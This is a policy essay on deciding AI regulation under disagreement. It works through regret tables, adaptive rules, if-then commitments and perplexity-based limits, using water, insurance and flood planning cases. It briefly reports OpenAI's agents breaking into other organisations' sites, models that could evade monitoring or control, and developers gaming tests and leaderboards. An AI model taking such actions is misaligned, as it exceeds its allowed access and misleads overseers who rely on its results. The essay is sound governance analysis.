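The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland in seven American states. In 2010 the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which jointly manage the river, began to study whether it could meet the states' needs until 2060. They combined many possible patterns of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for reservoir operation, producing 23,508 possible futures.

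One goal was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Existing management was likely to fail if the Colorado River's long-term average flow dropped below 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow averaged less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) Similar conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so people could take the problem seriously without trusting a climate model.

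The planners then tested four packages of measures such as desalination, water reuse and conservation. In the futures where the river declined, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package designed to prioritize the environment protected the lake less well, but its cost stayed between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion a year. The study left the choice of package to the states and the bureau, which went ahead with the measures with the least regret.

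In a 2015 follow-up, the RAND researcher Bloom compared packages that could change over time with two fixed plans. Keeping current management had the most regret if the river dried up, and building everything at once had the most regret if it stayed full. Bloom also found that if a severe decline was about 30% likely, none of the measures would be enough and the states would have to consider bigger changes, such as new ways of pricing water. So the states still had to consider probabilities, but they only had to judge whether a severe decline was more or less likely than about 30%, which is much easier than estimating exactly how likely it was.

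RAND's study of terrorism insurance was closer to the disputes over AI because it dealt with a law that legislators were arguing about. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. In 2002 Congress promised to pay part of the losses from very large attacks if insurers resumed coverage, and in 2007 it had to decide whether to renew that promise. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money.

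Lempert and colleagues report that both agencies had assumed Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied this assumption and 16 others over thousands of model runs. It found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money under a wide range of assumptions, including almost any level of compensation above zero. Congress renewed the guarantee. RAND says its analysis contributed to the debate, though how many votes it changed is unknown.

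### Working out the regrets

The table illustrates the calculation with invented losses for four AI policies if progress is slow, fast but manageable, or fast and dangerous. Losses include harm from AI, the cost of complying with rules and missed benefits. Under "reporting with triggers", developers report incidents and test results, and stricter duties begin if the results cross a threshold set in advance. The numbers in brackets are regrets.

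| Policy | Slow | Fast but manageable | Fast and dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 (0) | 10 (5) | 100 (90) | 90 |
| Reporting with triggers | 3 (3) | 5 (0) | 40 (30) | 30 |
| Licensing | 15 (15) | 8 (3) | 25 (15) | 15 |
| Moratorium | 50 (50) | 40 (35) | 10 (0) | 50 |

In the dangerous future, the moratorium is the best policy, with a loss of 10. Licensing loses 25, so its regret is 15. The last column shows the largest regret in each row, calculated the same way.

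*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that almost everyone agrees on discarding any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse. This rule eliminates none of the four policies, because each beats each of the others in at least one future. One way to choose among them is minimax regret, which picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that policy is licensing, with a largest regret of 15.

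Licensing is the minimax-regret choice because it is never far from the best policy in any of the three futures, though it isn't the best in any of them. That suits a government that can't tell which future is coming. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the same rule, which it describes as asking "what happens if we are wrong?", to competing models of the climate and the economy, and finds that it favours faster cuts in emissions. Minimax regret is also usually less cautious than the worst-case rule, maximin, which *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes as often too conservative.

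If licensing costs 35 in the slow future instead of the 15 in the table, because regulators are slow and small companies give up, its largest regret is 35. The recommendation then changes to reporting, whose largest regret is 30, even though nobody has changed their mind about the danger from AI.

### Two forecasters with different odds

People who do have probabilities can use the same table. Suppose one forecaster gives the slow, manageable and dangerous futures 60%, 30% and 10%, and a more worried forecaster gives them 30%, 30% and 40%. Weighting the original losses by these probabilities gives each forecaster's expected loss.

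| Policy | Less worried forecaster | More worried forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 13 | 43 |
| Reporting with triggers | 7.3 | 18.4 |
| Licensing | 13.9 | 16.9 |
| Moratorium | 43 | 31 |

Reporting is the best policy for the less worried forecaster. The more worried forecaster slightly prefers licensing but would lose only 1.5 by accepting reporting, while the less worried one would lose 6.6 by accepting licensing. They could therefore settle on reporting fairly easily, even though their estimates of the danger differ fourfold and neither has persuaded the other.

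The analysis can also start with each policy and work out which beliefs would justify it. If the chance of the manageable future stays at 30%, reporting has the lowest expected loss when the chance of the dangerous future is between about 1% and 34%. Below that range, having no rules is best. Licensing is best between about 34% and 68%, and the moratorium is best above that. On these numbers, reporting is the best policy whether the chance of the dangerous future is 2% or 30%, so a disagreement between people who hold those two estimates doesn't affect what the government should do.

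Not everyone would agree on reporting. A sceptic who gives the dangerous future 0.1% would rather have no rules, though reporting would raise that person's expected loss by only about half a point. Someone who gives it 70% would see reporting as a bad mistake, because its expected loss is 29.5, compared with 19 for a moratorium.

### Arguing about costs and futures

Anyone who dislikes the result can still dispute the losses in the table, which is sometimes an easier argument to settle than one about probabilities. Researchers can study how much licensing costs companies in other industries and how long approvals take, so evidence can help decide between 15 and 35.

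Other cells are much harder to fill in. The table assumes that reporting with triggers reduces the loss in the dangerous future from 100 to 40, which requires the triggers to go off in time and somebody to act on them. If they mostly failed and the loss was 80, reporting would still be the best policy for the less worried forecaster, with an expected loss of 11.3. But the more worried forecaster's expected loss would rise from 18.4 to 34.4, twice as much as under licensing, so reporting would no longer work as a compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies here too, because we have no more past cases for estimating what a rule would achieve in an unprecedented disaster than for estimating how likely the disaster is.

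People can also disagree about which futures belong in the table. Without the dangerous future, the largest regret is 3 for reporting and 5 for no rules, so it matters little which of the two a government picks. Suppose instead that the table keeps the dangerous future and adds an extreme one, where the losses are 1,000 with no rules, 900 with reporting, 600 with licensing and 100 with a moratorium. The moratorium's largest regret is still 50, but licensing's is now 500, so the moratorium is clearly the best choice by this measure.

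Minimax regret gives that future its full effect however improbable it is. Someone who wants a moratorium therefore only has to get one terrible future into the analysis, which someone who wants no rules has to keep out. Their dispute shifts from whether the danger is negligible to whether the analysis should include it. This is a weakness of the method for AI, because there is no historical record like the one the Colorado planners could use to decide which droughts were plausible.

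### Whether "good enough" is a good rule

Users of robust decision-making often look for a policy that does well enough in as many futures as possible, rather than relying on a single worst case. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) call this "robust satisficing" and recommend it over trying to maximise the expected value of the outcome. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough.

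Someone has to decide what counts as good enough. If the limit in the example is a loss of 25, licensing meets it in all three futures, reporting and having no rules each meet it in two, and a moratorium meets it in one. At a limit of 20, licensing, reporting and having no rules tie at two futures each. At 40, licensing and reporting both meet the limit in all three. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance from the method's developers on how small a regret has to be, and presume that decision-makers set their own limit.

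Mogensen and Thorstad see the attraction of the rule, because a policy that is best on one person's best guess may be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence can't exclude. The philosopher John Broome would accept this danger in climate policy. He advises people to settle on the best probabilities they can and maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad find it intuitively unwise to stake everything on one guess when the evidence supports many.

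Their more basic worry is that counting futures may be an implicit way of assigning probabilities. Suppose the limit is a loss of 10. Reporting meets it in two futures out of three and the moratorium in one. But an analyst could split the dangerous future into three, in which terrorists misuse AI, a government misuses it, or people lose control of it. If the losses are the same in each, the moratorium now meets the limit in three futures out of five and reporting in two, though nothing about the world has changed. The count treats all futures as equally likely, so dividing one into three triples its weight relative to the others.

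Analysts can avoid counting futures by testing policies against many sets of probabilities, such as those of the two forecasters. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that counting these sets doesn't implicitly assign them probabilities if the evidence is too thin for any one set to be correct. They aren't sure this argument will persuade people, and they think it fails for the ordinary version of the method, which counts futures, because exactly one future will happen.

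They also object to measuring "good enough" by regret, because a policy's regret depends on which other policies are on the list. Suppose someone adds a large subsidy for AI developers to the original table, with a gain of 20 in the slow future and losses of 30 and 120 in the others. The subsidy's largest regret is 110, so nobody would choose it. But licensing is now 35 worse than the best policy in the slow future, so its largest regret rises from 15 to 35. Reporting's stays at 30, so reporting wins, and a lobbyist could use such a proposal to defeat licensing.

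Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a limit that doesn't change with the options, such as a level of income or a number of deaths. They compare choosing a policy to holding an election. If 60% of voters want a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% want only a tax, the combination wins. If two versions of the combination are on the ballot, the 60% may split evenly between them, and the tax wins with 40%. Under approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable, the majority can back both versions and one of them wins. Looking for the policy that is best in the most futures can fail like the ordinary election, because similar policies can split the futures between them. Looking for a policy that is good enough in many futures avoids this, as approval voting does.

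Lempert and two co-authors defended using regret in 2003, arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards. That describes politicians well, but Mogensen and Thorstad's view seems better suited to catastrophe. If a disaster turned out to have been unavoidable, every policy would have zero regret, but nobody would call the outcome acceptable. A fixed limit still leaves the problem of equal counting, and Mogensen and Thorstad don't claim to have shown that the rule is right, only that it deserves more study.

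### Lempert's case for the method

Robert Lempert, who helped create robust decision-making, argues for using it much more widely. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) writes that 75 years of unprecedented growth in human activity have made some transformation of society inevitable, and that it is sure to surprise both experts and decision-makers. Experts who offer predictions in these conditions can lose the public's trust and get in the way of good decisions. Lempert wants them to use several models instead of one, keep learning, and work out solutions with the people affected.

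In a later essay, *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?*, Lempert lists disruptive new technologies among the results of that growth and warns that unaided intuition will fail. The essay is mainly about climate change, where Lempert thinks public debate has broken down, but the argument about trust applies to AI at least as well. Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated AI progress between 2022 and 2025, and a regulator who had justified a rule with either group's forecasts would have had to explain why they were wrong.

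The evidence that the method leads to better decisions is thin. Studies have looked at how people use its tools and what they think of them, but as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, the long-run results of these decisions won't be known for decades. Lempert and colleagues themselves wrote in 2006 that the claim would ultimately need testing. Supporters can point to cases, such as the Inland Empire, where people who disagreed about the future accepted the same plan. Such agreement is valuable and is what policymakers stuck on AI need most, but it doesn't show that the plan is good.

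The water cases were also easier because everyone who relied on the Colorado River wanted enough water, even if they disagreed about who should pay. People who want AI as fast as possible and people who never want AGI don't share a goal like that. Robust decision-making can test policies against several sets of values as well as several futures, but there may be no policy that both sides would find tolerable.

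### Whether anyone has used it on AI policy

Nobody appears to have completed a robust decision-making study of an AI law or regulation. RAND, which invented the method, has mostly recommended its general approach. In their review of AI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to stop debating precise probabilities and prepare for plausible, consequential futures that nobody is ready for. They expect plans made for difficult futures will often work in easier ones too. The moratorium in the table is a counterexample, since it does best in the dangerous future and worst in the other two.

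*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and recommends using it to find unintended consequences before a rule takes effect. A few researchers have come close to what robust decision-making requires. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) searched through combinations of measures against three harms from AI in the media. They had 31 measures for political manipulation alone, such as making publishers disclose their use of AI, which gives more than two billion combinations.

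Barnett and colleagues' software looked for combinations of policies that scored well on reducing harm, on cost and on public support. When all three counted equally, it chose only a few cheap and popular measures, and when reducing harm counted most, it chose many. This tested how the choice changes with people's values, but not how it changes with different futures, because they described each harm in three short stories set about five years ahead in the United States. A language model trained to match ordinary people's ratings judged how much each combination would help, so its scores estimate how much people think a policy would reduce harm, which could be quite different from how much it actually would.

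The closest match to the regret table is *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). It models a regulator who must decide how the leading developers should divide their computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. The regulator assigns no probabilities to the possible answers. For each rule and each possible answer, the model calculates how much higher the chance of catastrophe is than it would be under the best rule for that answer. The regulator then uses minimax regret, picking the rule whose largest increase is smallest.

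The model assumes that developing AI at full speed leads to catastrophe 75% of the time, and that a 12-month pause at the start reduces this to 40%. The regulator is unsure how to make AI safe, not whether it is dangerous. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration would reject the 75% assumption. The model also measures regret only by the chance of catastrophe, so it leaves out the benefits that people lose through delay, which someone like Cochrane would want included.

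The main obstacle to a full study is that it would need a model both camps accept. The Bureau of Reclamation had a detailed model of the Colorado when its study began, based on dams and rivers that engineers had measured for decades. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI regulation affects accidents, investment or a race with China. The developers of robust decision-making have suggested quicker versions that ask experts and the people affected to supply the numbers. Forecasting panels could do this for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks its panel for forecasts that assume slow or rapid progress, so it could ask how bad the outcome would be in each case under no rules, reporting, licensing and a moratorium.

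## Rules that change as evidence arrives

In the regret example, "reporting with triggers" worked as a compromise because stricter duties would begin only if test results crossed a threshold. Policy researchers call this kind of rule adaptive regulation. Under it, legislators impose some duties now and decide in advance who will review them, when, and on what evidence, so that officials can later tighten, loosen or end them.

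Adaptive regulation is easy to confuse with delay. John Cochrane suggests that governments respond to trouble in the labour market if and when it occurs, but this imposes no duty, sets no date and assigns nobody to look for trouble. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) applies the term "planned adaptation" only to programmes in which officials have committed in advance to re-examine the rule from scratch and somebody makes a systematic effort to collect new facts for that review.

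An adaptive rule keeps some of the option value of waiting because officials can still drop it. Companies have to comply in the meantime, but the government can seek out evidence instead of relying on whatever happens to turn up.

### Five devices

A review date is a deadline for a named body to reconsider a rule. The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the science behind its limits on six air pollutants every five years.

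A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The federal guarantee for terrorism insurance had one, so Congress had to decide in 2007 whether to continue the guarantee.

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out a product on a limited scale, under supervision and with some rules relaxed, so that regulators can see how it works before they write general rules. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes a similar approach to medicines, called "adaptive licensing". Regulators approve a drug earlier than usual, but only for the patients most likely to benefit, then follow those patients through registries and health records and change the licence as results come in. Both approaches suit harms that appear only in use and affect few people at first. They are much less suitable for a harm that could spread beyond the trial, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into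 other organisations' sites.

Delegated powers let an agency change a technical number without new legislation. In California, the committee staff who analysed SB 1047 wanted a state agency to be able to change the bill's threshold of 10^26 computing operations. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used fewer than 10^26 operations (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The staff had good reason for their proposal, because within about two years a threshold aimed at the most powerful models would have missed some of the most capable ones in the world.

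A trigger is an observable event or measurement that activates a duty or review set out in advance. Unlike a review date, a trigger may come at an unknown time or not at all.

These devices have different effects when officials can't agree on what to do. The difference matters because forecasters will probably still disagree when the review takes place.

| Device | What happens if officials can't agree | Who is likely to be pleased |
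|---|---|---|
| Review date | The rule stays as it is | Whoever likes the present rule |
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | People who want less regulation |
| Sandbox | The trial runs out and the ordinary rules apply | Whoever likes the ordinary rules |
| Delegated power | The old number stays | Developers whose models the old number misses |
| Automatic trigger | The stricter duty begins once the measurement crosses the threshold | People who want precaution |

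The choice of device therefore partly determines who gets their way if the evidence is inconclusive. A sceptic who accepts strict rules with a sunset clause gives something up but secures the default they prefer, as does a worried expert who accepts light rules with an automatic trigger.

### Planning for floods on the Thames

Flood planners combine several of these devices in a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. A chapter in Marchau, Walker and colleagues' *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2019) traces the method to the Netherlands, where planners had to update every strategic plan based on the old national climate scenarios when new ones came out in 2006. They wanted plans that would still work when the forecasts changed again.

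Their solution was to ask first under what conditions a measure would stop working, which they call its adaptation tipping point, and then when those conditions would arrive. Suppose one flood defence is good enough until the sea has risen by 1 metre, and another until it has risen by 2 metres. A new climate scenario changes the dates at which the sea is expected to reach those levels, but not the levels themselves. The planners then work out which measures could follow each one and draw the possible sequences like a metro map, with stations where they can switch measures. They use the map to decide what to do now, which later options to keep open, and which signals should prompt a switch.

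The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London from tidal flooding, uses this approach. According to *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme*, the first phase, up to 2035, consists mainly of maintaining the existing defences and reserving land for future ones. Between 2035 and 2050 the authorities will raise flood walls, and in about 2040 they will choose what to do about the Thames Barrier for the end of the century. Reserving land is a modest step that prevents building on sites the later options need.

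Officials check the Thames Estuary's population, homes, wildlife habitat and flood defences every five years, along with the latest climate projections, and update the whole plan every ten, as *Taking an adaptive approach* explains. The first full review found that the sea was rising faster. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) reports an average rise of 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with 1.43 between 1911 and 2018. The Environment Agency then brought forward the deadline for adapting defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050, and the decision about the barrier from 2050 to 2040, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

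So the plan adapted, though officials haven't yet had to make its most expensive choices. It may also be short of money. The IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding* puts the cost at £16 billion.

The new deadlines rested partly on improved climate models. The planners still needed forecasts because defences take years to build. Suppose a wall stops being adequate once the sea has risen 50 centimetres, and a replacement takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, it will rise another 10 centimetres during construction, so work has to start at 40 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year, work has to start at 30 centimetres. Two planners who expect different rates can agree on the wall, the replacement and the tipping point, and still disagree about the trigger for starting work. They will disagree more when the response is slower and the change is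 faster.

### How often American agencies adapted

Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told federal agencies to review their existing rules. But when McCray and colleagues examined 32 federal initiatives for revising rules, they found only five that had been carried out, had made substantive changes, and had used new evidence.

More than half failed because the researchers couldn't confirm that anyone had carried them out or that they had changed more than minor procedures. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. In a few other cases, agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence about their effects. Others gathered evidence without changing rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff didn't know of any rule that had changed as a result.

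Five out of 32 isn't the success rate of adaptive regulation, because most of the other 27 programmes never had both of its defining parts. The search was also informal, so it may have missed some programmes. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of laws that promise a review without saying who will collect the evidence.

The five that passed cover air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety and two sets of nutrition standards. The best developed is the EPA's regulation of airborne particles. The agency first measured all suspended particles, because officials worried about black smoke. Later studies linked harm to smaller particles, so the EPA changed the limit to cover those under 10 micrometres and then added one for those under 2.5. Its reviews of air pollutants have loosened some standards and tightened others. Congress also paid for ten years of research to inform upcoming reviews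 of the particle standard. The EPA could not have changed what it measured if Congress had only let it adjust the original number. AI regulators may need the same freedom if computing power turns out to be a poor guide to danger.

In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from the people who change the rule. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners and critics accused officials of resisting the board's recommendations.

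Outsiders, mostly Congress, tended to impose these arrangements on the agencies, which rarely wanted them. McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons. Reviews cost money, a change of mind can look like weakness, and rules that may soon disappear are hard to enforce. Companies may also prefer a bad but stable rule to one that keeps changing, and campaigners may fear having to reargue the same issue every few years.

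### If-then commitments

The best-known adaptive policy for AI is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky, METR, Paul Christiano and the British government, among others, helped to develop. A developer or government promises that if a model has a certain ability, certain protections must be in place. Transformer summarises one of Karnofsky's examples, a model that could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. A company could release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and would have to store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain a copy.

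To turn this into a rule, someone has to choose a test and a threshold. In an invented example, testers give volunteers harmless laboratory exercises that resemble the difficult steps in making a biological weapon. Trained specialists succeed 60% of the time, and novices with only a search engine succeed 10% of the time. The duty begins if novices using the model succeed 30% of the time. When tested, 11 of the 40 novices using the model succeed, or 27.5%.

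That is below the threshold, but with so few volunteers the true rate could plausibly be from about 16% to 43%. If the duty applies only when testers are confident that the rate is above 30%, the company can release the model as it is. If the duty applies unless they are confident that the rate is below 30%, the company has to add the protections first. The test doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but whoever writes the rule has to decide who bears the burden of proof, a point on which Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics disagree. Anthropic took the second, more cautious approach with Claude Opus 4.

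Transformer calls this approach "worldview-agnostic", because if the dangerous ability never appears, companies pay only for the plan and the tests. That limited cost is a good reason for a sceptic to accept such a rule, but the choice of threshold depends more on a person's worldview. Someone who puts the risk at 20% would probably want a threshold of 15%, while someone who puts the risk at 0.1% might want a threshold of 50%.

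Companies can make these commitments voluntarily, governments can require companies to write and keep their own, or governments can write the commitments themselves. Transformer prefers the second approach, which SB 1047 took. It argues that companies will break voluntary promises under competitive pressure, and that nobody yet knows enough about dangerous abilities to write specific thresholds into law.

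### Milestones that changed nothing

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set explicit triggers for reassessing their plans, such as an AI system independently completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were meant to stay hard for years, and policy did not change dramatically as a result. Sarma and colleagues think thresholds are hard to specify beforehand, that people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

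The history is weaker evidence against advance commitments than it looks, because few if any governments had promised to act when AI passed an examination. It shows that impressive results don't change policy by themselves, which is as much a reason to make such commitments as to skip them.

The point about disputed thresholds is stronger. Even people who can see the data could disagree about whether AI has "substantially automated" half of AI research. At Google DeepMind, AI was writing most of the production code without significantly speeding up progress. One observer could say that the threshold had been passed, while another could say it had not, because the remaining human work was the part that mattered.

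A government can respond to this by having a trigger start a review instead of imposing a duty. A review is easier to get right because officials can consider the circumstances, but a deadlock can return during it. Sarma and colleagues would use different evidence for different harms. Security rules should respond to a model's capabilities before its release, while help for workers can respond to observed job losses. The researchers add that governments still need to set up unemployment insurance and retraining years before the losses come.

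### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy shows how a trigger can itself depend on disputed forecasts. One of its thresholds is met if the company either observes AI speeding up AI progress or expects it to. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

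METR read the evidence differently. Five days earlier it had published its estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up, and in a separate review it judged that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The company and an outside evaluator with access to its internal data disagreed about the current speed-up as well as about the future.

Judging whether a threshold that counts expectations has been met requires a forecast. Someone who shares Erdil's view that a runaway speed-up is unlikely would have had less reason to declare it met in November than someone who shares Kokotajlo's. But there is a good reason to count expectations. If AI research does speed up sharply, the observations may come too late to prepare for it, a lead-time problem that flood planners also face.

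The wording of Anthropic's policy handles this fairly well. Either an observed or an expected speed-up triggers the duty, so a forecast can bring it forward, but a company that expected no speed-up would still have to act once it saw one. The weak point is who decides whether a speed-up has occurred, and METR's criticism of the August report suggests that the company shouldn't be the only judge.

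### A limit based on perplexity

In late November, OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants developers to track how well their models predict text. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next "token", usually a word or part of one, from an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it improves through rewards for good answers. Perplexity measures how unsure the model is about the next token after pretraining. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and lower is better.

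Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know which abilities they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a LessWrong post by Davidmanheim (2026), quotes the proposal that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

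A developer can accept such a limit without forecasting when its models will reach it, which is useful because the pace of progress has changed abruptly. In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. At the old pace, a model 0.1 above the limit would have taken four and a half years to reach it. At the new pace, it would take less than eight months. Someone who expects progress to slow down again loses little by accepting the limit, since on that forecast it is far away.

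On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with developers having to show that their safeguards work before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Their argument doesn't depend on any particular risk estimate, but it does require a way to measure the gap between AI and people.

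Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought basing a limit on loss had three drawbacks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 describes these drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an overall capability measure that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A developer could also game the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as capable. And a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan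 thinks is more likely to produce AI that doesn't do what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Davidmanheim adds that perplexity per token isn't comparable between companies, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. The first splits the passage into 100 tokens, so its loss is 0.8 per token, and the second splits it into 125, so its loss is 0.64. Only the second appears to have passed Pachocki's window. This objection is the easiest to answer, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix the problem.

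Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear than a score for predicting text, but they are much harder for an outsider to check, and people would argue about what they show. METR and Anthropic had just interpreted the last one differently. Pachocki's measure is fairly precise, but it only partly tracks danger, and less well than Kaplan's measures do. Using both kinds of measure, as Kaplan suggests, makes it harder to cheat, though developers would still have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict.

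### How adaptive rules fail

**Officials miss reviews.** Even the EPA's programme, the best of the five that McCray and colleagues found, fell behind its five-year schedule, and the agency started several reviews only after lawsuits and court orders. Reviews of human nutrition standards took place about every five years until the programme lost its core funding, and then became irregular. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that, without steady funding, systems for monitoring live indicators in AI also decay into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. It helps if missing a review has a consequence, such as the rule lapsing or a court ordering the agency to act.

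**Developers game the measure.** Kaplan's worry about loss applies to most AI tests. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for conversational style and submitted it to a public leaderboard, though it differed substantially from the version Meta released. They also cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from a well-known exam benchmark 57% of the time, which suggests the questions may have been in its training data. Regulators can keep test questions secret and replace them often, but developers have more reason to game a test that carries a legal duty than a leaderboard.

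**The regulated company holds the data.** After a plane crash, investigators can examine the wreckage, but the evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is on the developers' own computers. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share it, for fear of competitors and regulation. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are an example. Mengesha notes that the triggers in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are internal to each company, and proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and governments would file their if-then plans in advance. Some might have to post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when a trigger was met.

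**The rules change more slowly than the technology.** In a scenario from Transformer, a legislature takes 24 months to respond after AI crosses a threshold. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, as Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026, it will grow about elevenfold in that time. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated more recently, it will grow about a hundredfold. Legislators can avoid most of the delay by putting the duty into law beforehand, but then they have to choose the threshold when they know least about it. Mengesha warns that if the threshold is too low, false alarms discredit the rule and companies press to weaken it. If it is too high, harm builds up unnoticed.

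## Which policy designs hold up under different forecasts

An AI rule suits a divided government if neither sceptics nor worried forecasters would consider it a serious mistake. Four questions help to find such rules:

1. What does the rule cost if the forecasters who see little risk are right?
2. What harm does it prevent if the forecasters who see a lot of risk are right?
3. Does it produce information that the government would otherwise lack?
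4. Can the government undo it?

Asking what a policy costs and what it would prevent does roughly what the regret table did, without the invented numbers. It also matters whether the policy produces information and can be reversed, because forecasters will probably still disagree in five years, and a government will then want better evidence and the freedom to change course.

### The laws in force

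California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already regulate the companies that train the most powerful AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for and address catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident has to involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

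New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it substantially (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). She signed the amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits, in July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

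The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not these duties. Most leading developers signed a voluntary code on how to comply, but Meta refused.

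| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
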